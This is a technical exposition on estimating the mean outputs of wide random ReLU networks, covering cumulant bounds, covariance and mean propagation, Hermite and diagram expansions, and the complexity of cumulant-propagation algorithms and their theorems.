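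At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, this is about 0.08. So for a fixed input, the variance of an output typically differs by 28 percent between random draws of the earlier weights, which is substantial for a network considered wide.

Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proves similar results for a broad class of activation functions. At fixed depth, in a network of width n, the cumulants of order k over random weights are zero for odd k and at most of order n^(1−k/2) for even k, so the fourth is at most of order 1/n and the sixth at most of order 1/n². He also derives recursions for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants. For ReLU and for functions like tanh, the solutions depend on the depth L and width n mainly through the ratio L/n. He calls this ratio the effective depth and conjectures that it plays the same role for other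 activation functions. Corrections of order 1/nʲ often grow like Lʲ, so if depth and width increase together at a fixed ratio, the network does not become Gaussian. Many of these ideas first appeared in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 monograph by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that uses the looser standards of proof common in physics.

Dunbar and Aaronson rely on the monograph's approximation, which omits effects of order 1/n². The networks' outputs become nearly independent only if the 1/n terms it keeps are also small. For most activation functions, making the dependence exponentially small in the depth requires a width exponential in the depth.

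Dunbar and Aaronson wanted near-independence so that they could restate a conjecture of the Alignment Research Center for neural networks. The original conjecture concerns a property that random circuits are extremely unlikely to have. It states that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm accepts, while for 99 percent of random circuits the algorithm accepts no explanation. In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, the circuits are tanh networks with depth proportional to log n, and the property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries ±1 gives an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

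### One network with random inputs

We now fix the weights and let the input vary. Hanin's argument relied on random weights, so it no longer applies. But each pre-activation is still a weighted sum of many activations, Zᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼXⱼ, and the Xⱼ vary with the input. If no small group of terms dominates the sum and the Xⱼ are only weakly dependent, the central limit theorem suggests that Zᵢ is close to Gaussian over inputs. Wu and colleagues start from this intuition.

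A single activation is far from Gaussian. A ReLU activation whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean zero has a skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) of about 1.6. If 256 such activations were independent, their sum with random Gaussian weights would typically have a skewness of only about 0.025, positive or negative. So at every layer the ReLU makes the distribution non-Gaussian, and the next matrix multiplication makes it nearly Gaussian again.

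This Gaussian differs from the one in the infinite-width theory, which is over random weights, where every neuron has mean zero and all odd cumulants vanish. Here the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. Each neuron has its own mean and variance, which depend on the weights, and the third cumulants are small but not zero.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on how small the cumulants are. For r pre-activations in the same layer, with neuron indices i₁, …, iᵣ, the squared cumulant averaged over networks satisfies

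$$\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\kappa[Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_r}]^2\Big]=\begin{cases}O(n^{2-r}) & \text{if every index appears an even number of times,}\\ O(n^{1-r}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Taking square roots gives the typical sizes below, with constant factors left out.

| Cumulant over inputs | Typical size at most | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean κ[Z₁] | 1 | 1 |
| Variance κ[Z₁, Z₁] | 1 | 1 |
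| Covariance κ[Z₁, Z₂] | n^(−1/2) | 0.06 |
| Any third-order cumulant | n^(−1) | 0.004 |
| κ[Z₁, Z₁, Z₁, Z₁] or κ[Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂] | n^(−1) | 0.004 |
| Any other fourth-order cumulant | n^(−3/2) | 0.0002 |

To see why repeated indices matter, pretend again that the activations are independent. The covariance of Z₁ and Z₂ is then the sum over j of W₁ⱼW₂ⱼ Var(Xⱼ). Each of the n terms has size about 1/n and a random sign, so most of the sum cancels and about 1/√n remains. In the variance of Z₁, the weights appear as W₁ⱼ², which is never negative, so nothing cancels and the n terms add up to order 1. Fourth-order cumulants behave the same way, since W₁ⱼ²W₂ⱼ² is never negative but W₁ⱼW₂ⱼW₃ⱼW₄ⱼ has a random sign. Repeating an index does not always prevent cancellation, since in κ[Z₁, Z₁, Z₁] the weights appear as W₁ⱼ³, whose sign is still random.

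Real activations are not independent, so the proof has to account for their dependence. Squaring a cumulant of order r gives two copies of it, with r weights in each. When we average over the Gaussian weights, only terms in which the weights match up in pairs, both leading to the same neuron, survive. Each of the r pairs contributes a factor of 2/n, so together they contribute a factor of order n^(−r). This multiplies sums of products of the previous layer's cumulants. Wu and colleagues show, by induction over the layers, that such a sum grows no faster than n if it cannot be split into separate factors. When every index appears an even number of times, each pair can lie within a single copy, which leaves two separate sums and a bound of n² × n^(−r). Otherwise at least one pair must link the copies, which leaves a single sum and a bound of n × n^(−r).

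The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe it can be extended. It also treats the depth L as fixed, and the hidden constants may grow quickly with L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a variance-normalized error of at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The ratio L/n also governs the corrections over random weights.

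## Propagating means and covariances layer by layer

The pre-activations of a wide random network are nearly Gaussian, and the simplest way to use this is to treat them as exactly Gaussian at every layer. We then need only means and covariances to get from one layer to the next. Wu and colleagues use two versions of this approach. Covariance propagation keeps the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, while mean propagation keeps only the means and the average variance. They are the cases K = 2 and K = 1 of a general method that can also keep higher cumulants.

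### One layer of the calculation

Suppose the activations entering a layer have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives pre-activations Z with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution.

To apply the nonlinear function φ, the algorithm replaces Z with a Gaussian vector Y that has the same mean and covariance, then computes the mean and covariance of φ(Y). This replacement is exact in the first hidden layer, where Z is Gaussian. From the second layer on, it discards the third and higher cumulants of Z.

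Take one neuron whose pre-activation Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let α = μ/σ. Write p for the standard Gaussian density and Φ(α) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than α. For ReLU, the algorithm needs three numbers:

$$a=\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)]=\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\,p(\alpha),$$

$$b=\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\alpha)+\mu\sigma\,p(\alpha),$$

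$$c=\frac{\partial a}{\partial\mu}=\Phi(\alpha).$$

The new mean is a and the new variance is b − a². The slope c is the probability that the neuron is on: a small increase in the pre-activation passes straight through when the neuron is on and has no effect when it is off. It is also the slope of the straight line that best fits ReLU under the distribution of Y. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026), a recent paper that uses these formulas, proves that the covariance between one neuron's pre-activation and another neuron's activation depends on the nonlinear function only through this slope:

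$$\mathrm{Cov}[Y_i,\phi(Y_j)]=c_j\,\mathrm{Cov}[Y_i,Y_j].$$

When both neurons pass through the ReLU, multiplying by both slopes is only an approximation, and this is what covariance propagation does.

For example, a neuron with μ = 1 and σ = 1 has a ≈ 1.08, b ≈ 1.92 and c ≈ 0.84, so its activation has variance 0.75. A neuron with μ = −1 and σ = 1 is usually off, with a ≈ 0.083, b ≈ 0.075, c ≈ 0.16 and an activation variance of 0.068. If the two pre-activations have covariance 0.1, the estimated covariance of the activations is 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.1, or about 0.013.

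The full algorithm starts from the input distribution, with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix. For each hidden layer, it then

1. replaces μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ,
2. computes a, b and c for every neuron from its mean and variance,
3. sets each mean to aᵢ and each variance to bᵢ − aᵢ², and
4. multiplies each off-diagonal covariance Σᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼ.

After the last hidden layer it multiplies the means by the final weight matrix and returns the result.

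Almost all the FLOPs go to computing WΣWᵀ. This takes two matrix multiplications of 2n³ FLOPs each, or 3n³ in total if the second computes only the distinct half of the symmetric result. AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas*, a guide for contestants, gives a figure of about 404 million FLOPs for width 256 and 8 layers, which is close to 3n³ per layer. Wu and colleagues count about 7n³ per layer for their implementation, or about 4.8 × 10⁸ FLOPs on the standard test network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers. That equals about 730 forward passes, so covariance propagation has to get its variance-normalized error below about 1/730 to beat plain sampling on this network.

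### The covariance of two activations

The product cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ is the first term of an infinite series for the covariance of two activations. The series uses Hermite coefficients, now for a Gaussian Y with any mean and variance:

$$\hat\phi_k^{(\mu,\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb E\Big[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)\Big].$$

Integration by parts shows that the coefficient of degree k is the k-th derivative of E[φ(Y)] with respect to μ. So the coefficient of degree 0 is the mean a, and the coefficient of degree 1 is the slope c. For ReLU, the coefficient of degree 2 is p(α)/σ, which is large when the kink at zero lies near the middle of the neuron's distribution and tiny when the neuron is almost always on or almost always off.

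Expanding both activations in Hermite polynomials, as in Dunbar and Aaronson's series for correlations, and subtracting the product of the means gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\phi_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Y_i,Y_j]^k,$$

where the superscripts i and j mean that each neuron's coefficients use its own mean and variance.

The case where both pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1 is simple enough to work through. The Hermite coefficients of degrees 1 to 4 are then 1/2, 1/√(2π), 0 and −1/√(2π). With ρ for the correlation, the series is

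$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\frac{\rho^6}{160\pi}+\cdots$$

An exact formula is also available in this case, because the kernel formula for ReLU networks already contains the expected product of two such activations. Subtracting the product of the means, 1/(2π), gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)-1}{2\pi}.$$

| Correlation ρ | Exact covariance | First term | First two terms | Shortfall of first term |
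|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0258 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 27% |

At width 256, two different neurons in a layer typically have a correlation of about 0.06, so the first term alone is about 2 percent too small. This error shrinks as the network gets wider. But every neuron has correlation 1 with itself, so the last row of the table gives the variance of a single activation. Using only the first term would make the variance in that row 27 percent too small at any width. For the neuron with μ = −1 and σ = 1, it would give a variance of 0.025 instead of 0.068.

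Errors in the variances also affect the estimates more than errors in the covariances. The next layer multiplies the variances by squared weights, so errors in the same direction add up, while errors in the covariances mostly cancel. In a wide network with two hidden layers, truncating the variances as well would give an estimated variance of about 1 for the second-layer pre-activations, when the true value is about 1.36. For a second-layer neuron whose pre-activation has mean zero, the estimated mean activation would then be 14 percent too low.

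This is why the algorithm computes variances exactly, as b − a², and approximates only the off-diagonal covariances. The exact calculation takes little compute because it involves one neuron at a time. Wu and colleagues tested a version without exact variances, and its error stopped falling as the width increased.

### Keeping only an average variance

A faster method would keep only the means. If it treated each pre-activation as a fixed number equal to its mean, it would always return zero, because the inputs have mean zero and ReLU(0) is 0. Wu and colleagues tested a less extreme version, which Christiano and colleagues called mean propagation in 2022. It assumes that every pre-activation has variance 1, but in a wide network the true variances are about 2 in the first hidden layer, 1.36 in the second, 1.01 in the third and 0.79 in the fourth.

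With one hidden layer, assuming a variance of 1 instead of 2 makes every mean activation too small by a factor of √2. The variance-normalized error is about 0.04, which plain sampling reaches with 25 inputs. A wider network has the same error, because the assumed variance is just as wrong.

The mean propagation of Wu and colleagues repairs this with one extra number, the average variance v of the activations in a layer. It starts with v = 1. At each layer it

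1. multiplies the means by W,
2. gives neuron i the variance v × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²,
3. computes a and b for each neuron, and
4. sets the new v to the average of bᵢ − aᵢ².

One number is enough because each neuron in the next layer receives input from all n activations Xⱼ. The neuron's variance is mostly the sum of Wᵢⱼ² Var(Xⱼ), and since the weights are independent of these variances, replacing each variance with the average changes the sum by a fraction of about 1/√n. The covariances that mean propagation ignores enter with random signs and also change the neuron's variance by a fraction of order 1/√n, around 6 percent at width 256. The squared error of the final estimate is therefore of order 1/n, compared with 1/n² for covariance propagation. With one hidden layer there is no error, because the inputs have equal variances and no correlations.

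Mean propagation takes about 4n² FLOPs per layer. On the standard test network this is 1.1 million FLOPs, less than two forward passes, so it needs very little accuracy to beat sampling with the same compute.

AIcrowd describes a version that keeps a separate variance for each neuron, which takes about 2.7 million FLOPs for width 256 and 8 layers. Wu and colleagues agree that this would be more accurate, and use the average variance only because it fits the pattern of their higher-order methods. But separate variances cannot improve the 1/n rate, because the ignored covariances still contribute an error of that order.

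### Earlier work on moment propagation

Most of these formulas come from research on how noise in a network's input, or uncertainty about its weights, affects its output. *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1999) already gave the mean and variance of ReLU and several other functions under a Gaussian input.

In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) propagated means and variances through deep networks to train networks that also output the uncertainty of their predictions. They derived the method from assumed density filtering, a general technique that replaces a complicated distribution with a simple one after each step of a calculation. Their simple distribution treats all neurons as independent, so the method does not track covariances.

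Assuming that neurons are independent can cause large errors. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of m hidden neurons that all copy the same standard Gaussian input, and an output that averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that assumes independence gives 1/m. The assumption is much safer in wide random networks, where the effects of the covariances largely cancel.

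Also in 2018, Bibi and colleagues derived the exact covariance of two ReLU activations for pre-activations with mean zero, and used it to study how noise affects image classifiers. In the random networks considered here, this formula applies only to the first hidden layer. That layer's activations have positive means, so the next layer's pre-activations generally have nonzero means. Bibi and colleagues replaced deeper networks with a piecewise-linear approximation. In *Decomposing Neural Networks as Mappings of Correlation Functions* (2022), Fischer and colleagues explained how to propagate cumulants of any order using Hermite expansions. According to Wu and colleagues, the implementation and error analysis in that paper concentrated on covariances. Fischer and colleagues also trained small models on these estimates.

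Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) derived the series for the covariance of two activations in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. It holds for any means and variances, and for any activation function whose mean under a Gaussian has a known, differentiable formula. They checked it for ReLU with unit variances, a correlation of 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An earlier approximation by Anqi Wu and colleagues (2019) had a largest error of 0.116.

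Wright and colleagues also tested the method on random ReLU networks with He initialization, 100 neurons per hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. In 200 trials with 4-layer networks, they divided the output variance estimated from 75,000 samples by the variance each method predicted. The ratio averaged 1.010 (standard deviation 0.011) for their method and 1.155 (standard deviation 0.311) for the method of Bibi and colleagues. The comparison shows that the Gaussian approximation works well at moderate width, but 75,000 samples are too few to measure very small errors because sampling noise alone changes such a ratio by about half a percent.

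### Exact covariances

Kuang and Lin avoid truncating the series by deriving closed formulas for the covariance of two activations with any means and variances, for ReLU, GELU, sine and two other functions. Their main tool is Stein's identity, E[X f(Y)] = Cov(X, Y) E[f′(Y)], which holds when X and Y are jointly Gaussian and X has mean zero. ReLU is not smooth, so they first derive the formulas for GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape, and then take the limit of GELU(λx)/λ, which approaches ReLU(x) as λ grows. The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to their output.

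Kuang and Lin compared their exact formulas with Wright and colleagues' series on small Bayesian networks, whose weights are random. The series became more accurate as the number of terms increased from one to five, but the exact formulas were more accurate still.

Even exact covariances do not make the calculation exact beyond one hidden layer, because it still uses the Gaussian approximation. In another of Kuang and Lin's examples, a hidden neuron equals 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron turns on only if this value exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both equal to 1, exceeds 3 about 2 percent of the time. Multiplying the output by a large enough weight makes the resulting error as large as we like.

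Wu and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that, in wide random networks, replacing the first term of the series with the exact covariance has an effect that is lower-order in the width and would barely change the mean squared error. It would also add little computation, since each extra term takes only about n² operations per layer, far fewer than the matrix multiplications.

A rough calculation for two hidden layers supports the practical conclusion. The omitted terms typically raise or lower the variance of a second-layer neuron by about 0.8/n, which at width 256 is about 0.2 percent of its value. This adds a variance-normalized error of about 0.02/n² to the final estimate, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ at that width. Plain sampling would need about three million inputs to reach an error that small, while covariance propagation takes about as much computation as 600 forward passes on this network.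 The calculation also suggests that "lower-order" is slightly too strong, because the total error of covariance propagation falls as 1/n² too. Exact covariances could therefore reduce the error by a constant factor, probably a small one, but the error will fall faster with width only if the algorithm tracks how the pre-activations differ from a Gaussian.

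## Tracking higher-order cumulants

Covariance propagation treats the pre-activations as Gaussian, so its squared error falls only as 1/n². Wu and colleagues reduce the error to order 1/n^K by tracking all cumulants up to a chosen order K. The general algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input, where every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is zero. It updates the cumulants at each matrix multiplication and each nonlinear function, then returns the estimated means of the outputs. The Alignment Research Center calls methods of this kind deduction-projection estimators, because they describe each layer by the best fit from a fixed family of distributions.

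### The linear step

Cumulants are linear in each of their arguments. For example, κ[2X + Y, Z] = 2κ[X, Z] + κ[Y, Z]. So if Z = WX, the third-order cumulants of the pre-activations are

$$\kappa[Z_{i_1},Z_{i_2},Z_{i_3}]=\sum_{j_1,j_2,j_3=1}^{n}W_{i_1j_1}W_{i_2j_2}W_{i_3j_3}\,\kappa[X_{j_1},X_{j_2},X_{j_3}],$$

and a cumulant of order r has r weights and r sums. A table of numbers with several indices is a tensor, and summing over shared indices in this way is a tensor contraction.

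Evaluating the formula directly would take about n^(2r) operations, since each of the n^r entries is a sum of n^r terms. It is much faster to apply W to one index at a time, first summing over j₁, then j₂, and so on. Each pass computes n^r numbers at 2n FLOPs each, so r passes take 2rn^(r+1) FLOPs. The highest order dominates, so the linear step takes on the order of n^(K+1) FLOPs. At width 256, this is about 10¹⁰ FLOPs per layer for third-order cumulants and 1.4 × 10¹² for fourth-order ones, even after using symmetry to skip redundant operations.

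### The diagram formula

The nonlinear step is harder because it mixes cumulants of different orders. If φ(z) = z², for example, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1^2,Z_2]=\kappa[Z_1,Z_1,Z_2]+2\,\kappa[Z_1]\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_2],$$

so the covariance after the nonlinear function depends on a third-order cumulant before it.

A similar expansion exists for every polynomial. We write each φ(Z) as a sum of powers, treat Zᵏ as k copies of Z, divide the copies into groups, and multiply the cumulants of the groups. But ReLU is not a polynomial, and truncating a power series would not work well even for smooth functions, because infinitely many terms have similar size. A group with one copy contributes a mean, a group with two copies of the same neuron contributes a variance, and neither shrinks as the network gets wider.

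Wu and colleagues deal with this by adding up all these means and variances in advance. The result is the Hermite coefficient φ̂ₖ from the previous section, which uses the neuron's own mean and variance. In the example, φ̂₁ = 2κ[Z₁] accounts for the second term and φ̂₂ = 2 for the first. The general formula is

$$\kappa[\phi(Z_1),\dots,\phi(Z_r)]=\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_r\ge 0}\Big(\prod_{v=1}^{r}\frac{\hat\phi_{k_v}^{(v)}}{k_v!}\Big)\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[S].$$

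Here neuron v supplies k_v copies of Z_v, π is a way of dividing all the copies into groups, and κ[S] is the joint cumulant of the copies in group S. Each π is called a diagram, because we can draw the copies as points and the groups as lines joining them. The sum includes a diagram only if

- it is connected, meaning that we can get from any neuron to any other through shared groups, and
- every group of one or two copies contains copies from two different neurons.

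The table shows three diagrams for the third-order cumulant of three activations.

| Copies of Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ | Groups | Product of cumulants | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | {Z₁, Z₂}, {Z₂, Z₃} | Cov[Z₁, Z₂] Cov[Z₂, Z₃] | Yes |
| 1, 1, 3 | {Z₁, Z₂}, {Z₃, Z₃, Z₃} | Cov[Z₁, Z₂] κ[Z₃, Z₃, Z₃] | No, it is not connected |
| 1, 4, 1 | {Z₁, Z₂}, {Z₂, Z₃}, {Z₂, Z₂} | Cov[Z₁, Z₂] Cov[Z₂, Z₃] Var[Z₂] | No, it has a group with two copies of one neuron |

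The disconnected diagram belongs to the product of Cov[φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)] and E[φ(Z₃)], a separate term in the expansion of E[φ(Z₁)φ(Z₂)φ(Z₃)]. Including the diagram that contains neuron 2's variance would count that variance twice, because neuron 2's Hermite coefficients already account for it.

The covariance series of Wright and colleagues is the special case with two neurons and Gaussian Z. Only groups of two then have nonzero cumulants, and each must pair a copy of Z₁ with a copy of Z₂, so there are equally many copies of each, say k. There are k! ways to pair them, and this factor cancels one of the two factors of 1/k!. Connectedness rules out k = 0, which leaves their series.

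### What the higher cumulants change

With a single neuron, the formula gives corrections to the mean activation:

$$\mathbb E[\phi(Z)]=\hat\phi_0+\frac{\hat\phi_3}{6}\,\kappa[Z,Z,Z]+\frac{\hat\phi_4}{24}\,\kappa[Z,Z,Z,Z]+\cdots$$

The first term is the Gaussian approximation. To see the effect of the others, take the variable from the first section that equals 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean after a ReLU is 0.90, but the Gaussian approximation gives 1.20. Because the variable has mean zero, φ̂₃ is zero for ReLU, so the third-order term, which accounts for skew, is zero. The variable's standard deviation is 3 and its fourth cumulant is 414. With φ̂₄ = −1/(27√(2π)), the fourth-order term is about −0.25 and lowers the estimate to 0.94.

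For three different neurons, the largest terms are

$$\begin{aligned}\kappa[\phi(Z_1),\phi(Z_2),\phi(Z_3)]\approx{}& c_1c_2c_3\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_2,Z_3]+c_1d_2c_3\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_2,Z_3]\\&+d_1c_2c_3\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_3]+c_1c_2d_3\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_3]\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_2,Z_3],\end{aligned}$$

where c is the slope φ̂₁ and d is φ̂₂. In a wide network, covariances between different neurons are of order 1/√n and third-order cumulants of order 1/n, so all four terms have similar sizes. The last three do not require any third-order cumulants in the input. This is how non-Gaussian behaviour first arises: the pre-activations of the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, but the ReLU turns their covariances into third-order cumulants.

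The algorithm cannot sum infinitely many diagrams, so it uses the bounds on cumulants to decide which ones to drop. A diagram is negligible if its square, averaged over networks, is at most of order 1/n^K. For the covariance of two activations at K = 3, the terms above this threshold are

$$\begin{aligned}&c_1c_2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]+\tfrac12 d_1d_2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]^2+\tfrac12 d_1c_2\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_1,Z_2]\\&\quad+\tfrac12 c_1d_2\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_2,Z_2]+\tfrac14 d_1d_2\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_1,Z_2,Z_2].\end{aligned}$$

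Covariance propagation uses only the first of these.

### Power cumulants for repeated neurons

The diagram formula still holds when the same neuron appears more than once, but truncating it no longer works. For example, in κ[X₁, X₁, X₂], where X = φ(Z), the formula treats the two appearances of neuron 1 as different neurons, so it allows groups with one copy of Z₁ from each. Such a group has cumulant Var[Z₁], which does not shrink with width, so there are again infinitely many terms of similar size.

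The solution is to rewrite the cumulant so that no neuron appears twice:

$$\kappa[X_1,X_1,X_2]=\mathrm{Cov}[X_1^2,X_2]-2\,\mathbb E[X_1]\,\mathrm{Cov}[X_1,X_2].$$

Since X₁² is just another nonlinear function of Z₁, we can apply the diagram formula with φ² for neuron 1 and φ for neuron 2. Wu and colleagues call a joint cumulant of powers of different variables, such as Cov[X₁², X₂], a power cumulant. For ReLU, the Hermite coefficients of every power have exact formulas. Those of φ² begin with b = E[φ(Y)²] and 2a, where a is the mean activation, so the largest part of κ[X₁, X₁, X₂] is

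$$2a_1(1-c_1)\,c_2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2].$$

If neuron 1 has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, this equals 0.140 c₂ Cov[Z₁, Z₂]. The leading terms of the original formula give 0.077 c₂ Cov[Z₁, Z₂], which is 45 percent too small at any width.

The algorithm computes every power cumulant whose exponents add up to r, then combines them to get the ordinary cumulants of order r. For r = 3, these power cumulants are the means of cubes, the covariances between squares and first powers, and the third-order cumulants of distinct neurons. For r = 2, the method gives the exact Gaussian variances of covariance propagation.

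### One extra number when K is odd

The expression for the covariance at K = 3 contains a fourth-order cumulant, κ[Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂]. Both this cumulant and κ[Z₁, Z₁, Z₁, Z₁] are typically of order 1/n, as large as a third-order cumulant. Setting them to zero would leave a squared error of order 1/n², the same order as with covariance propagation. But tracking every fourth-order cumulant through the network would increase the computation per layer from order n⁴ to order n⁵. The same problem arises for every odd K with cumulants of order K + 1 in which each neuron appears an even number of times.

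Fortunately, a single number gives a good enough approximation. By the linear step,

$$\kappa[Z_1,Z_1,Z_2,Z_2]=\sum_{j,k,l,m}W_{1j}W_{1k}W_{2l}W_{2m}\,\kappa[X_j,X_k,X_l,X_m].$$

The product W₁ⱼW₁ₖ has a random sign unless j = k, when it averages 2/n. The same goes for W₂ₗW₂ₘ. Most of the other terms cancel, leaving

$$\kappa[Z_1,Z_1,Z_2,Z_2]\approx\frac{4}{n^2}\,T,\qquad T=\sum_{j,l}\kappa[X_j,X_j,X_l,X_l].$$

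T is the full trace of the fourth-order table. It grows no faster than n, which is consistent with a cumulant of order 1/n. For a single neuron the approximation is 12T/n², because four copies can pair up in three ways.

The algorithm refines this by using the actual weights in place of their averages. With M = WWᵀ, it sets

$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j,Z_k,Z_l]\approx\frac{T}{n(n+2)}\big(M_{ij}M_{kl}+M_{ik}M_{jl}+M_{il}M_{jk}\big).$$

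The algorithm computes a new T after applying the nonlinear function. This takes little computation because T involves at most two different neurons at a time. When K = 1, the full trace is the total variance of the activations, and mean propagation stores this variance as an average.

These two corrections are the main difference from the 2022 version of cumulant propagation, in Appendix D of *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. In that version, which was for arithmetic circuits, additions use the linearity of cumulants, and multiplications use identities such as

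$$\kappa[XY,Z]=\kappa[X,Y,Z]+\kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y,Z]+\kappa[Y]\,\kappa[X,Z].$$

These rules are exact unless high-order cumulants are dropped. They apply directly to polynomials, but no finite combination of additions and multiplications equals a ReLU, so ReLUs require Hermite coefficients.

### The augmented version

Between one number and the complete table of order K + 1 there is room for a compromise. For K = 3, the augmented version replaces T with the n × n matrix

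$$B_{jk}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa[X_i,X_i,X_j,X_k].$$

Passing B through the weights takes on the order of n³ operations per layer, far fewer than the n⁴ that third-order cumulants already require. In general, the augmented version keeps the table of order K + 1 except for its traceless part, which gives zero when we set any two indices equal and sum over them. If K is even, it also keeps the full trace of the table of order K + 2.

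The squared error still falls as 1/n^K, but with a smaller constant factor. Whether the improvement is worth the extra computation depends on the width. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, at width 256 the augmented version takes about 1 percent more FLOPs for K = 3 and about six times as many for K = 4. The increase is large at K = 4 because the extra diagrams raise one term in the count from 224n⁴L to 3,083n⁴L. The leading term, 5n⁵L/4, exceeds the raised term only at widths above about 2,500.

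### The factorized version

Most of the computation in cumulant propagation goes into the table of order K. For K ≥ 3, the factorized version stores this table in a compressed form and produces the same estimates in O(n^K) time instead of O(n^(K+1)).

For K = 3, it represents the table by three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns:

$$\kappa_{i_1i_2i_3}=\frac16\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{J}A_{i_{\sigma(1)}m}\,B_{i_{\sigma(2)}m}\,C_{i_{\sigma(3)}m}.$$

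Here σ runs over the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, which makes the result symmetric. The linear step now replaces A, B and C with WA, WB and WC. This takes 6n²J FLOPs, which is of order n³ if J is proportional to n. We add two tables in this form by placing their matrices side by side.

Such a representation exists because of the way third-order cumulants arise. In the formula for three activations, the first term multiplies an existing cumulant by three slopes, so it only rescales the rows of A, B and C. Each of the other terms is a product of two covariances that share a neuron, and we can write it as

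$$c_i\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}\,d_j\,\mathrm{Cov}_{jk}\,c_k=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(c_i\,\mathrm{Cov}_{im}\big)\big(d_m\,\delta_{jm}\big)\big(c_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_{km}\big),$$

where Cov_ij is short for Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ], and δ_jm is 1 if j = m and 0 otherwise. This has the required form with n columns. The terms that come from T also need a number of columns proportional to n, as do the corrections for entries with repeated neurons. In total, each layer adds 6n columns.

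For K > 3, the algorithm writes the table of order K as a sum of products of two smaller tables, each with several indices but no more than K − 1. This works because the diagrams large enough to matter at order K contain no closed loops, so one can cut each diagram in two at a single neuron.

The disadvantage is that the number of columns keeps growing. After ℓ layers J is 6nℓ, so the total cost for K = 3 is of order n³L² instead of n⁴L. At width 256, the three matrices hold more numbers than the full table from the fifteenth layer on. The leading terms of the operation counts are

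$$\tfrac73 n^4L+252n^3L\quad\text{(basic)},\qquad 30n^3L^2+39n^3L\quad\text{(factorized)}.$$

With width 256 and 4 hidden layers, these imply roughly a fivefold saving in compute, far less than the factor of 256 that the powers of n suggest. Beyond about 27 layers at this width, the factorized version would take more compute than the basic one.

### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two results about these algorithms. Theorem 5.1 fixes the depth L and polynomial activation functions φ₁, …, φ_L, and draws the weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The tolerance ε(n) may depend on the width. It must lie between 0 and 1 and must not shrink faster than every power of n, meaning that for some fixed k, ε(n) ≥ 1/nᵏ at all sufficiently large widths. The theorem states that there is an estimator G such that, for every such tolerance and every output neuron i,

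$$\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon(n))_i-\mathbb E_X[M_\theta(X)_i]\big)^2\Big]=O\big(\varepsilon(n)^2\big)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

and G runs in time O(n²/ε²). This is also the time that sampling takes, so the theorem guarantees a match up to a constant factor. Theorem 5.2 adds the condition ε(n)² = O(1/n²) and reduces the running time to O(n/ε²), which beats sampling by a factor of n. The basic algorithm proves the first theorem and the factorized version proves the second.

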